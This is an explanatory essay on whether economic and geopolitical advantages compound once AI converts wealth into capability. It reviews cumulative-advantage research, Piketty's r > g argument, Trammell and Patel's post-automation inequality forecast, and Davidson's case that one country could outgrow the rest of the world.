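# Whether Power Advantages Compound Once AI Converts Wealth into Capability

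## What it means for an advantage to compound

An advantage compounds when the richer, more capable or more powerful party uses its lead to extend it. Savings grow this way when interest earns interest, and sociologists have studied the pattern in science, schools and careers since the 1960s. With artificial intelligence (AI), money can now buy computing power to do mental work that once only skilled people could do. If that work earns more money, and the money buys more computing power, then a person, company or country that starts ahead might stay ahead, or might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

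Strictly speaking, a lead compounds only when having it makes it grow, so that the ratio between leader and follower rises. Many leads grow for a while and then shrink. A leader can also add more each year than a follower does while the ratio between them falls.

### From capital to capability and back

Capital, or wealth available to invest, buys compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute yields capability, which is what an AI system, or all of a party's AI systems together, can do. The owner uses that capability for cognitive labor, which is mental work done by a person or a machine, such as writing software, drafting contracts or designing chips. This labor brings in income, and the owner spends some of it on influence through campaign donations, lobbying or media ownership. That influence can then win the owner contracts, lower taxes or weaker rules. The owner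 reinvests the remaining income, so the next round begins with more capital.

Most of these links are old. Landowners and industrialists reinvested their profits and bought political influence long before computers existed. AI changes the link between money and cognitive labor. Until recently, anyone who wanted the work of a thousand engineers had to find a thousand engineers willing to take the job. Engineers take two decades to raise and train, their wages rise when employers compete for them, and they can quit, strike or talk to the press. These constraints limited what rich employers could do, and wages gave part of the gains to people who owned little. A company that runs AI systems pays for chips and electricity, and it can start a thousand more copies as soon as it has the hardware.

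In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) examine unequal access to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. They argue that running many agents in parallel is closer to directing a "distributed workforce" than to using a better tool. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly argue that one motivated criminal or terrorist with AI help could do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money.

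Access to this workforce is uneven at the top. Sharp and colleagues note that only a few large technology firms can afford to train frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. They also describe two ways the loop could strengthen. Dominant firms could use their private data to build better agents, which would attract more users and so bring in more data. Autonomous systems could also speed up a shift of national income from labor to capital. Economists track that shift with the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers.

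Sharp and colleagues gather mixed evidence on jobs, most of it from before autonomous agents. Employment across the whole economy looks fairly stable, but firms in industries exposed to AI have hired fewer junior staff. They also give reasons to expect the opposite outcome. If capable agents become cheap, a startup could run operations that once needed a large payroll, and a citizens' group could draft policy proposals and run campaigns that only a well-funded lobby could manage before.

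So the loop may well close without the lead compounding, because a closed loop means only that having more helps a party get more, and this is true of the follower as well as the leader.

### Absolute gap, relative gap and share

Much disagreement about inequality comes from people measuring different gaps. The absolute gap is the difference between two parties' holdings, and the relative gap is the ratio between them. Rigney (2010), in *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, illustrates this with two bank accounts, one holding $1,000 and the other $100, which both earn 10 percent a year. After ten years they hold $2,594 and $259. The difference has grown from $900 to $2,335, but the ratio is still ten to one. Rigney calls this a "relative" Matthew effect because the richer saver gains more, but the relative gap has not changed, so the lead has not compounded by the definition above.

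A leader's share of the total can fall even if its ratio to an existing rival stays the same. Suppose a leader holds 4 and its only rival holds 1, giving the leader 80 percent of the total. If three newcomers arrive with 1 each, the leader's share drops to 50 percent. Shares matter most where parties compete for something fixed, such as seats in a parliament or customers in a saturated market, because one party can gain only what another loses.

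None of these measures suits every purpose. Compounding is a claim about the ratio, but the absolute gap can matter too. A leader with a modest ratio but a large absolute gap can match everything its rival spends and still have money left for a project the rival cannot attempt.

### A test for compounding

A simple formula helps to sort the arguments about AI. Suppose that a party's holding A, which may be wealth, capability or power, grows at the rate

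dA/dt = c × Aᵖ

where c stands for how productively the party uses what it has and p for how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × Aᵖ⁻¹. With p below 1 that rate falls as the holding gets bigger, so a follower with the same c grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio shrinks toward one. When p is exactly 1, size makes no difference to the percentage rate and the ratio stays where it started. Above 1, bigger holdings grow faster in percentage terms, and the ratio rises without limit.

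When p = 0.5, the absolute gap between holdings grows while the relative gap shrinks. Under this rule, the square root of each holding rises at the same constant rate. Suppose the leader starts with 4 and the follower with 1, so their square roots are 2 and 1. Once each root has risen by 10, the roots are 12 and 11 and the holdings are 144 and 121. The difference has grown from 3 to 23, which on its own would suggest that the leader is pulling away, but the ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.2.

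| Rule, same c for both | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 80% |
| p = 0.5, later | 144 | 121 | 23 | 1.2 | 54% |
| p = 1, later | 40 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 80% |
| p = 2, later | 20 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 16 | 94% |

The table uses a different later moment in each row to give convenient numbers. With p = 2, the leader's holding would become infinite soon after the moment in the table. No real holding can become infinite, so a p above 1 can describe only part of history.

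When p is 1, a party with a higher c pulls away steadily. If it grows 5 percent a year and the other grows 3 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 36 years. If the higher c comes from skill or luck, the lead widens for reasons unrelated to its size. If it comes from size itself, as when large investors get better returns than small ones, then p is in effect above 1. When p is below 1, the ratio settles toward a fixed level even if c differs. With p = 0.5 and a leader whose c is twice the follower's, the ratio tends toward 4, whatever their starting sizes.

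For wealth, the natural starting point is p = 1. The two rates that then matter are r, the return a unit of capital earns in a year, and g, the growth rate of the economy. If an owner reinvests the whole return, her wealth grows at r, so it rises relative to the economy's output whenever r exceeds g. This comparison is central to the economist Thomas Piketty's account of inequality. In practice, taxes and spending make her wealth grow more slowly than r.

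Proportional growth has long been a benchmark. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017), a study of citations in a management journal, traces it to Gibrat, who held in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Network researchers estimate an exponent much like p from data on how the rate at which members gain links depends on how many they already have. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) points out that small departures from proportionality in networks may eliminate the hubs, the few members with very many links, or produce super-hubs.

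The formula treats each party's growth as independent of the other's, but the two can be linked. A follower who copies the leader grows partly by drawing on what the leader already has, and a government that taxes the leader to pay for everyone else's schooling changes both parties' growth at once. Either copying or taxation can close a gap that would have widened if growth depended on p alone.

### Cumulative advantage

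Sociologists usually call the process cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. The sociologist Robert K. Merton took the second name from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. His paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to describe how famous scientists get most of the credit for joint papers and for discoveries that unknown colleagues also made independently. Recognition then brings better facilities, which help produce the next result. Merton tied this to a wider principle about ratios, under which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". Six American universities produced 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 percent of the PhDs who later became laureates. He could not tell from these figures whether the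 cause was the universities' accumulated advantages or where the most gifted students chose to go.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton expected such gaps to widen only until countervailing processes dampened them, and he warned that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading".

Later writers used the term "cumulative advantage" so loosely that the sociologists DiPrete and Eirich sorted out its meanings in a 2006 review. In the loosest sense, it describes paths that diverge over time. The stricter sense requires that how much someone has already accumulated directly affects how much they accumulate next. *Unequal Pathways through American Universities* (Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab, 2011) applies this distinction to students' progress toward a degree. Two students' progress may diverge because one had better schooling all along, which fits only the loose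 sense. The strict sense applies if falling behind on credits in the first year itself makes the second year harder.

Even the strict sense is weaker than compounding, because with p = 0.5 a larger holding causes larger gains but the ratio of the larger holding to the smaller one still shrinks. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, make a related distinction between one person's accumulation and divergence between people, since two people can both accumulate while the gap between them narrows. They also caution that a process with an upper bound, in which nobody becomes infinitely rich, can still magnify small early differences and make it hard for those behind to catch up.

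To show that an advantage causes further advantage, a researcher has to compare parties who were alike before one of them got ahead. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) makes such a comparison using a Dutch program that gives early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. Reviewers score the proposals, and the funder gives grants only to applicants above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was close to a matter of chance.

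Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26 percent later won a midcareer grant, compared with 10 percent of those who narrowly lost. Not counting the original grant, the winners had received on average €40,000 more in research funding than the losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight, when their total was more than twice the losers'. After 10 to 16 years, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers. Later funding showed no such jump between neighboring ranks elsewhere on the list, so a hidden difference in talent is an unlikely explanation.

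Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the first grant did not measurably improve the winners' scientific output. Part of the gap between winners and losers came from the losers' own choices, since only 40 percent of them applied for the midcareer grant, against 59 percent of the winners. A lead can apparently widen because the follower stops competing, even if the leader has become no better at the work. But application rates don't explain the whole gap. Among those who did apply, about 44 percent of winners succeeded, against only 25 percent of losers.

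Results from other funding systems are less dramatic. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares scientists in the United States who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. Those who missed received $0.29 million less per person from the agency over the first five years, but the difference disappeared in the next five. The Dutch result therefore establishes that an early lead can, in the strict sense, cause a later one, but not that leads generally last, and it gives no estimate of p.

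### Four views of AI leads

There are four views of what will happen when the advantage is control of AI. On the first, AI will replace workers so thoroughly that nearly all income goes to capital, and those who own the most at the start will pull ahead for good. On the second, a single country or company will outgrow the rest, because AI speeds up growth and does so most for whoever has the most AI. On the third, AI leads will fade as rivals copy the leader's methods, hire its staff and sell similar products for less. On the fourth, politics will decide how much of a lead its holder can keep, through taxes, competition law, alliances and control of the state.

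## The view that owners of capital pull ahead for good

The case for permanent divergence is older than modern AI. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that the return on capital, r, normally exceeds the economy's growth rate, g. Suppose r is 5 percent a year and g is 2 percent. A family living off its fortune can spend three-fifths of the return, reinvest the rest and keep pace with the economy. If it reinvests four-fifths instead, its wealth grows at 4 percent and doubles relative to the economy in about 35 years. According to Mankiw's *Why Inheritance Is Not a Problem* (2014), Piketty thought living standards would come to depend less on skill and effort and more on inheritance.

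Piketty regarded the fairly equal decades of the mid-twentieth century as an exception. He attributed them mainly to the Great Depression and two world wars, according to a summary in the academic review journal Jotwell. Many economists disagreed. In *Yes, r > g. So What?*, Mankiw (2015) rejected both the "endless inegalitarian spiral" and the global capital tax that Piketty wanted as a remedy.

AI has revived the forecast. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work. Without strong redistribution, they write, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" when machines reach that point, or to their heirs.

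### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Capital has always needed workers, so as owners accumulate more of it, each unit earns less and each hour of work becomes more valuable. A worker who has two hammers, for example, gains little from a third. Whether owners' share of income rises or falls depends on how fast the return on capital drops. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a capital stock of 300 that earns 10 percent. Owners receive 30, or 30 percent of income. If they double the stock and the return drops to 4 percent, they receive 24 out of an output of roughly 120, and their share falls to 20 percent. If the return drops only to 7 percent, they receive 42 out of roughly 125, and their share rises to about 34 percent.

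The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor, determines which of these outcomes occurs. When it is below one, as most estimates for the past suggest, accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income. The rich could therefore save heavily without pulling ever further ahead, because their saving raised other people's wages.

*Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental?* criticizes a different part of the argument, a formula in which the ratio of wealth to income tends toward the net saving rate divided by the growth rate. Net saving is the saving left after replacing worn-out capital. With net saving at 10 percent of income, a slowdown in growth from 2 percent to 1 percent would double the ratio from 5 to 10. But a bigger capital stock needs more replacement, so to keep net saving at 10 percent as growth approached zero, people would have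 to save nearly everything they produced. In standard theories, which fit American data better, net saving falls to zero along with growth, and the ratio rises only modestly.

Other critics doubted that capital was the main problem. *The critique of Piketty and his reply* (Piketty, 2014) replies to the economist Larry Kotlikoff, who traced inequality to skewed pay. That objection loses its force if hardly anyone earns a living from work.

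### When machines no longer need workers

Once robots can build, run and repair other robots, a shortage of workers no longer lowers the return on capital. Trammell and Patel expect machines to stay useful as they multiply and capital's share of income to approach 100 percent. Income would then be distributed like wealth, which is much more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth.

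They expect the Gini coefficient for income to pass 0.75, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Shares in companies are likely to gain the most. The wealthiest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public stock held by households, and the bottom half own 1 percent, which gives a Gini coefficient for stock ownership of about 0.9 or more. Ownership of young private companies is even more concentrated.

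Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share could rise a long way but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. He argues that, unless machines make labor completely worthless, the share can get that high only if capital grows without limit. People will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation plus what they require for delaying consumption, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. Depreciation could be much higher, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If depreciation were 30 percent and people required 3 percent for waiting, capital would have to earn 33 percent before depreciation, however much of it already existed. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level, and accumulation would then stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

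Trammell and Patel themselves cite a 30 percent depreciation rate for the processors that run AI. But as Albrecht notes, robots that build robots could make replacement cheaper and so lower the hurdle. Much of the forecast holds despite his objection, since the capital share in rich countries has historically been 20 to 40 percent. Wealth can also concentrate without full automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), capital and labor remain complements, which keeps the transition bounded, but persistent differences in investors' returns still produce a few very large fortunes.

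A separate difficulty is that early automation is funded partly by workers' savings, which shrink as workers lose income. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which automation can continue without those savings, because saving out of income from physical capital and AI labor covers the investment needed. If that investment is 30 and owners save half their income, they need an income of 60. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it slightly lowers output, provided it shifts enough income toward owners' saving. This result assumes a fixed saving rate for each kind of income. Breakaway also does not imply that workers become poorer, because AI that complements human labor can raise their income at the same time.

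The view that owners of capital pull ahead for good also assumes that today's valuable assets will stay valuable, which they may not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), quotes Andrew Cote, who compares the view to someone in 1850 predicting that any nation without large coal reserves would be desperately poor two centuries later. If the scarce input keeps changing, the owners of the previous one lose ground. Trammell and Patel accept a version of this argument. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income today, and expect that share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. A change in the scarce input would shift wealth among owners but do little for people who own nothing, and rich investors can spread their wealth across many inputs that might become scarce.

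### A frozen distribution and a widening one

People who fear permanent inequality from AI often forecast either that the distribution of wealth will freeze or that it will keep widening.

The blogger L Rudolf L expects AI to freeze each person's share of wealth, even if the economy grows spectacularly. In Scott Alexander's summary of the argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, AI takes over all labor, including founding companies, so nobody can move up by working. AI also gives everyone about equally good investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate. Most of the increase in inequality would come just before the freeze, when people who happened to own the right AI stocks became vastly richer than everyone else.

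A fixed lead is permanent even though it does not compound, and anyone who starts with no wealth will continue to have none without help. Trammell and Patel estimate that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Trammell and Patel agree that inequality would settle after full automation, but only if everyone

- faced the same tax rate,
- suffered no shocks to their wealth,
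- saved the same share of their income, and
- earned the same return.

Even if inequality stopped widening, it would settle at an extreme level. They suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, compared with a highest recorded national figure of 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They treat taxes as a political question and leave out shocks, though luck alone can widen gaps in wealth. They forecast that inequality will keep widening because the wealthiest will probably save more and earn higher returns than average.

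One of Alexander's own examples shows how easily a freeze can break down. He imagines that investments grow a thousandfold in a year and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a billionaire has $1 trillion. The ratio between their investments is still 40,000 to one. But a neighbor who spent the whole basic income has only the next payment, so two people who began as equals are now $25 million apart.

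### Why r above g is not enough

Piketty compared the growth of fortunes with the growth of an economy in which most people lived on wages. The comparison changes when nearly all income comes from capital, because the economy then grows only as fast as the owners of capital reinvest.

Let r be the return after depreciation, the same for everyone, and let s be the share of the return that an owner saves. Her wealth then grows at s × r. Adding up all owners gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

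g = average s × r

where the average gives more weight to larger fortunes. Since people consume part of their income, the average s is below one, and r exceeds g automatically. This tells us nothing about divergence. If everyone saves 75 percent and r is 20 percent, every fortune and the economy as a whole grow at 15 percent, and no ratio changes.

An owner's share of total wealth changes at the rate (s − average s) × r. When everyone earns the same r, only differences in saving can make shares diverge, and a higher r makes them diverge faster. If r varies between people, differences in returns can also make shares diverge. The table compares someone who saves 90 percent of her return with someone who saves 60 percent, assuming continuous compounding.

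| Return r | Saver of 90% grows at | Saver of 60% grows at | Difference | Ratio doubles in | Change in ratio over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 1.5 points | 46 years | 4.5 times |
| 30% | 27% | 18% | 9 points | 8 years | about 8,100 times |

At today's returns, the wealth gap between a thrifty family and a less thrifty one takes generations to become dramatic, but at a 30 percent return it takes a few decades. As thrifty families come to own a larger share of all wealth, the average saving rate rises toward theirs, so the economy grows faster and less thrifty families fall behind even though they are getting richer.

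The same arithmetic weakens the claim that those who start richest stay richest. Suppose the person who saves 60 percent starts with a thousand times as much wealth as the one who saves 90 percent. If both earn a 30 percent return, the higher saver still overtakes in about 77 years, and would eventually do so from any starting gap. An initial lead compounds only if being rich causes people to save a larger share or earn higher returns.

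Past evidence shows that the rich save a larger share of their income. Piketty attributed this to their needing less of it for subsistence. Trammell and Patel doubt that explanation because saving rates keep rising with income far above the level where subsistence matters. They say their forecast requires only that differences in saving rates persist, whatever the cause. Such differences are enough to widen the wealth gap, but they leave open whether today's rich or the most patient people would end up with the most wealth.

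### Why the rich might keep earning more

Returns provide a stronger link between initial wealth and later growth. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's data showing that larger American university endowments earned higher returns from 1980 to 2010. Piketty attributed this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments. Researching a deal costs about the same for an investor with $1 million as for one with $1 billion, but only the second can easily afford it.

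AI might remove this advantage by giving everyone an excellent adviser, which is why L Rudolf L expects equal returns. Trammell and Patel agree that personal investing genius will stop mattering, but they point out that people with larger budgets can still buy better advice. If the cost of good advice rises more slowly than the size of a fortune, the rich pay a smaller percentage of their wealth for it and keep a higher return.

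Advice also cannot get a small investor into a company that does not sell shares to the public. Much of the economy's growth comes from young firms that expand quickly, largely by taking business from older ones. While these firms are private, their gains go mainly to founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US nonfinancial corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

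They link the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and publishing the details can destroy their worth, so private investors who can examine the company offer a better price than the stock market would. Extreme inequality would reinforce the trend, since a company gains little by selling shares to small savers who own almost nothing.

The increase to 19 percent measures where capital is held. It does not show that private investors earn more after adjusting for risk, and four-fifths of corporate capital remains in public companies that anyone can invest in. Small investors can also invest in private companies indirectly, because public companies own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap in returns by valuing intangibles better or by pooling small savings cheaply, but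 they think the gap is unlikely to disappear. Even a small gap would be enough for wealth to diverge. If two people each save 80 percent of their returns and earn 36 and 30 percent a year, the ratio of their wealth doubles in about 14 years.

Differences in appetite for risk also make fortunes diverge, even when everyone can buy the same investments. If a bet doubles or halves the stake on a coin toss, someone who stakes everything each time is back where she began after one win and one loss, while someone who always stakes half her wealth is 12.5 percent ahead. Half is the stake given by the Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if saving rates and opportunities are equal, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

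### New founders and old families

Today, entrepreneurs keep changing who is richest. A founder with little money can build a company worth billions and keep part of it, so the largest new fortunes do not all go to people who were already the richest. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems found companies, because an AI entrepreneur is capital and the founder's share would go to its owner.

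Wages also give each new generation a way to build wealth. People start saving from their pay when young, grow richer with age and spend much of their savings in retirement. Without wages, a child's wealth relative to others of the same age would depend on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they pass on.

Critics of Piketty have long answered that fortunes do not survive this process. Arnott and Bernstein (2015) list the causes: spending, charitable gifts, taxes, bad investments and bequests split among several heirs. Trammell and Patel agree that heirs who squander their inheritance have limited how long family fortunes last, and think this would be the only limit left after automation. They expect families to respond by setting up trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. Foundations could last as well. American law requires them to pay out about 5 percent of their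 assets a year, but one that earned 30 percent would still grow by about 25 percent. And when a family does spend its fortune, the families that keep theirs end up with a larger share of the remaining wealth.

Alexander observes that when a fortune is split among four children, and each share among four more, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Having four heirs every 30 years reduces the growth of wealth per person by about 4.6 points a year. At a 5 percent return, that more than cancels the 1.5-point advantage that a family saving 90 percent of its returns has over a one-child family saving 60 percent. At a 30 percent return, the advantage is 9 points, so the thriftier family keeps pulling ahead despite its many heirs. Alexander also expects some rich people to have few children, so large families would break up particular fortunes without ending concentration.

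### Countries that can no longer catch up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers but little equipment, so they could grow by importing machines and methods developed elsewhere. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation ends this advantage, since a robot factory gains nothing from being near underemployed people. They expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital each starts with, citing work by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz.

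On that view alone, poor countries would grow as fast as rich ones, and the relative gap between them would stay the same unless differences in saving or returns widened it. Foreign investors could still build in a poor country, but most of the income would go to them.

Natural resources are an exception, and American firms are already building data centers in Gulf states partly because of their oil. But resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so they could not make most poor countries much richer. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

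### Whether today's owners would remain the owners

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it "basic math". He attacks their unstated premises, including that humans will keep owning most capital and that property claims will survive at any scale. *On Owning Galaxies* likewise calls it a failure of imagination to think that people will one day exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* objects that Trammell and Patel skip the transition, during which voters would demand redistribution long before owners could ignore them. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, thinks rule by a few owners is a narrow possibility between human extinction and abundance for everyone.

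Differences in saving rates make it more important whether AI systems can own property. Mowshowitz argues that if they can, they will end up with all of it. An AI system that consumed nothing could reinvest its entire return. If it and a human both earned 30 percent a year, and the human saved 90 percent of that return, the AI system's wealth would double relative to the human's about every 23 years, and even the most patient family would own a shrinking share of the economy.

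## The view that one country or company could outgrow the rest

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to leave countries' incomes roughly proportional to their starting capital, which would make relative gaps permanent without widening them. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country could instead end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output.

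Davidson starts from the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 to mean a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Military force is the obvious way to get one, but Davidson looks for an economic route, in which the leader attacks nobody and grows until everyone else is negligible. He calls the argument speculative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

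### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. This is the p = 1 case, in which their relative sizes stay the same.

Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, to break this pattern. Countries have always been able to turn output into more machines, but not into more workers. With AGI, chips and robots do the work, so the extra output can buy more workers too. He argues that this, together with older feedback loops in the economy, produces superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

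The argument depends on the older loops. If technology stands still, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output but leaves the percentage growth rate the same. In the formula dA/dt = c × Aᵖ, robots that build robots give p = 1, however fast they build. For p to exceed 1, a larger economy must also improve its technology faster.

Davidson illustrates such growth with a hyperbolic equation, which corresponds to p = 2:

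Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation is easier to follow in terms of 1/Y, which falls by k every year. Suppose k is 0.05, the leader's output starts at 1 and the follower's starts at 0.5.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
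| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 50% | 4.5% |

In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 20, while the follower's reaches 1, where the leader began. The follower is always 20 years behind, but the gap in output widens because the leader adds more and more in 20 years. Davidson makes the same point with less extreme numbers. If growth is 3 percent a year, a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large.

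There is some historical support for acceleration. According to an essay from the grant maker Open Philanthropy, the bigger the human economy has become, the faster it has doubled, on average. But that pattern is for the whole world, and it doesn't show that the biggest country grows fastest. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

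Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that the unit that grows is really the trading bloc, while the equation treats each country as if it didn't trade. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output, by itself or with partners. It could then refuse to trade with the rest and still outgrow them, which would let it insist on terms that protect its lead.

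He thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to 8 percent. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio grew eightfold, as Britain's share did, the American share of world output would be about 70 percent. The same calculation for China gives two-thirds. The analogy is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8 percent, so it is little help in judging whether a country that already has a quarter of world output can take most of the rest.

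An alliance would not need such a leap. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, a thin majority. He leaves out some allies, such as South Korea, but on his figures the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone left.

The threshold of half also depends on both sides being equally good at turning output into growth. In the equation, a party's growth rate is k × Y, so a country with 25 percent of world output could outgrow a bloc with 75 percent if its k were more than three times as high. Better AI might give the country that advantage for a while, but the bloc might erase it by copying the AI.

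Davidson next considers the objection that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, is spread across many countries, and American firms could not quickly replace the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. He replies that even if a sudden decoupling cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, a country that had more than half of the total would still have more than half. He adds that the country could also decouple gradually, and that an economy doubling every year, or even every week, would soon make up the lost output.

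That reply assumes that everyone's output shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose a leader with 60 percent of world output falls to a third of its former size, while the others, who keep the suppliers that are hardest to replace, fall only to two-thirds. The leader's share drops to about 43 percent, and by Davidson's reasoning it would now lose. Gradual decoupling is the better answer, but it gives the others more time to learn from the leader.

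### Copying, and the effort to prevent it

Davidson finds one objection, diffusion, fairly convincing. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. In AI, he points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which copied and improved on American companies' training techniques for its R1 model. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on answering, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its outputs, and they can take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy.

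Ordinary business could spread even more of the gains from AI to other countries. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and cheap mental work is most valuable where factories and workers are plentiful. So Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. An AI system might direct workers in Germany using existing machines to build advanced robots. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer could keep much of the profit. The robots and the next generation they built would both be in Germany.

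To block diffusion, the American government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. A company earns money by selling abroad and doesn't bear the loss when its sales shrink its country's lead, so it has a strong incentive to sell. Davidson therefore thinks that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doubts that the United States, as now governed, would make that effort, especially if it meant shutting out other democracies and leaving everyone poorer in the meantime.

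He describes two situations in which it might happen. A small group could seize power in a coup, use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade it chose. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending current export controls on AI chips.

The objection greatly weakens the original argument. The equation alone implies that the leader wins by default, but once followers can copy the leader, it wins only if it maintains a costly policy that its own companies want to evade. How strong the policy must be depends on the relative speeds of feedback and imitation, which RAND, an American research institute, has modeled formally. Davidson says he is most uncertain about this point.

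### Splitting the winners

Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent that could be used against the bloc's own members. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after a few more rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

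Davidson offers four replies. People may take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. They may share an ideology that no smaller faction could rally around. AI might help them make binding promises not to split. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half from breaking away. He finds the ideology and government replies the most convincing.

The reply about government works for a country as a whole, but it offers citizens little reassurance, since whoever controls the government can decide who shares in the growth. The objection is more serious for an alliance. At 50.5 percent the bloc needs every member, but once it is far ahead of its rivals it needs hardly any of its members, and the smaller ones can foresee this.

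### Claiming the solar system

A country could also grow by taking what nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but his main example is solar energy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

Expanding into space would increase the leader's share only if the race for space were winner-takes-all. If a country with 60 percent of world output could claim only 60 percent of the solar system, its share would stay the same. Davidson leaves open which outcome is more likely. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist a larger claim, though the leader might calm them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

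A country that claims new resources only in proportion to its share of output could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually its technology reaches physical limits, and the others catch up. Output then depends on resources. If everyone's resources had not changed, the lead would disappear. But if the leader took 90 percent of the solar system while it was ahead, it would keep about 90 percent of output after its technological advantage was gone.

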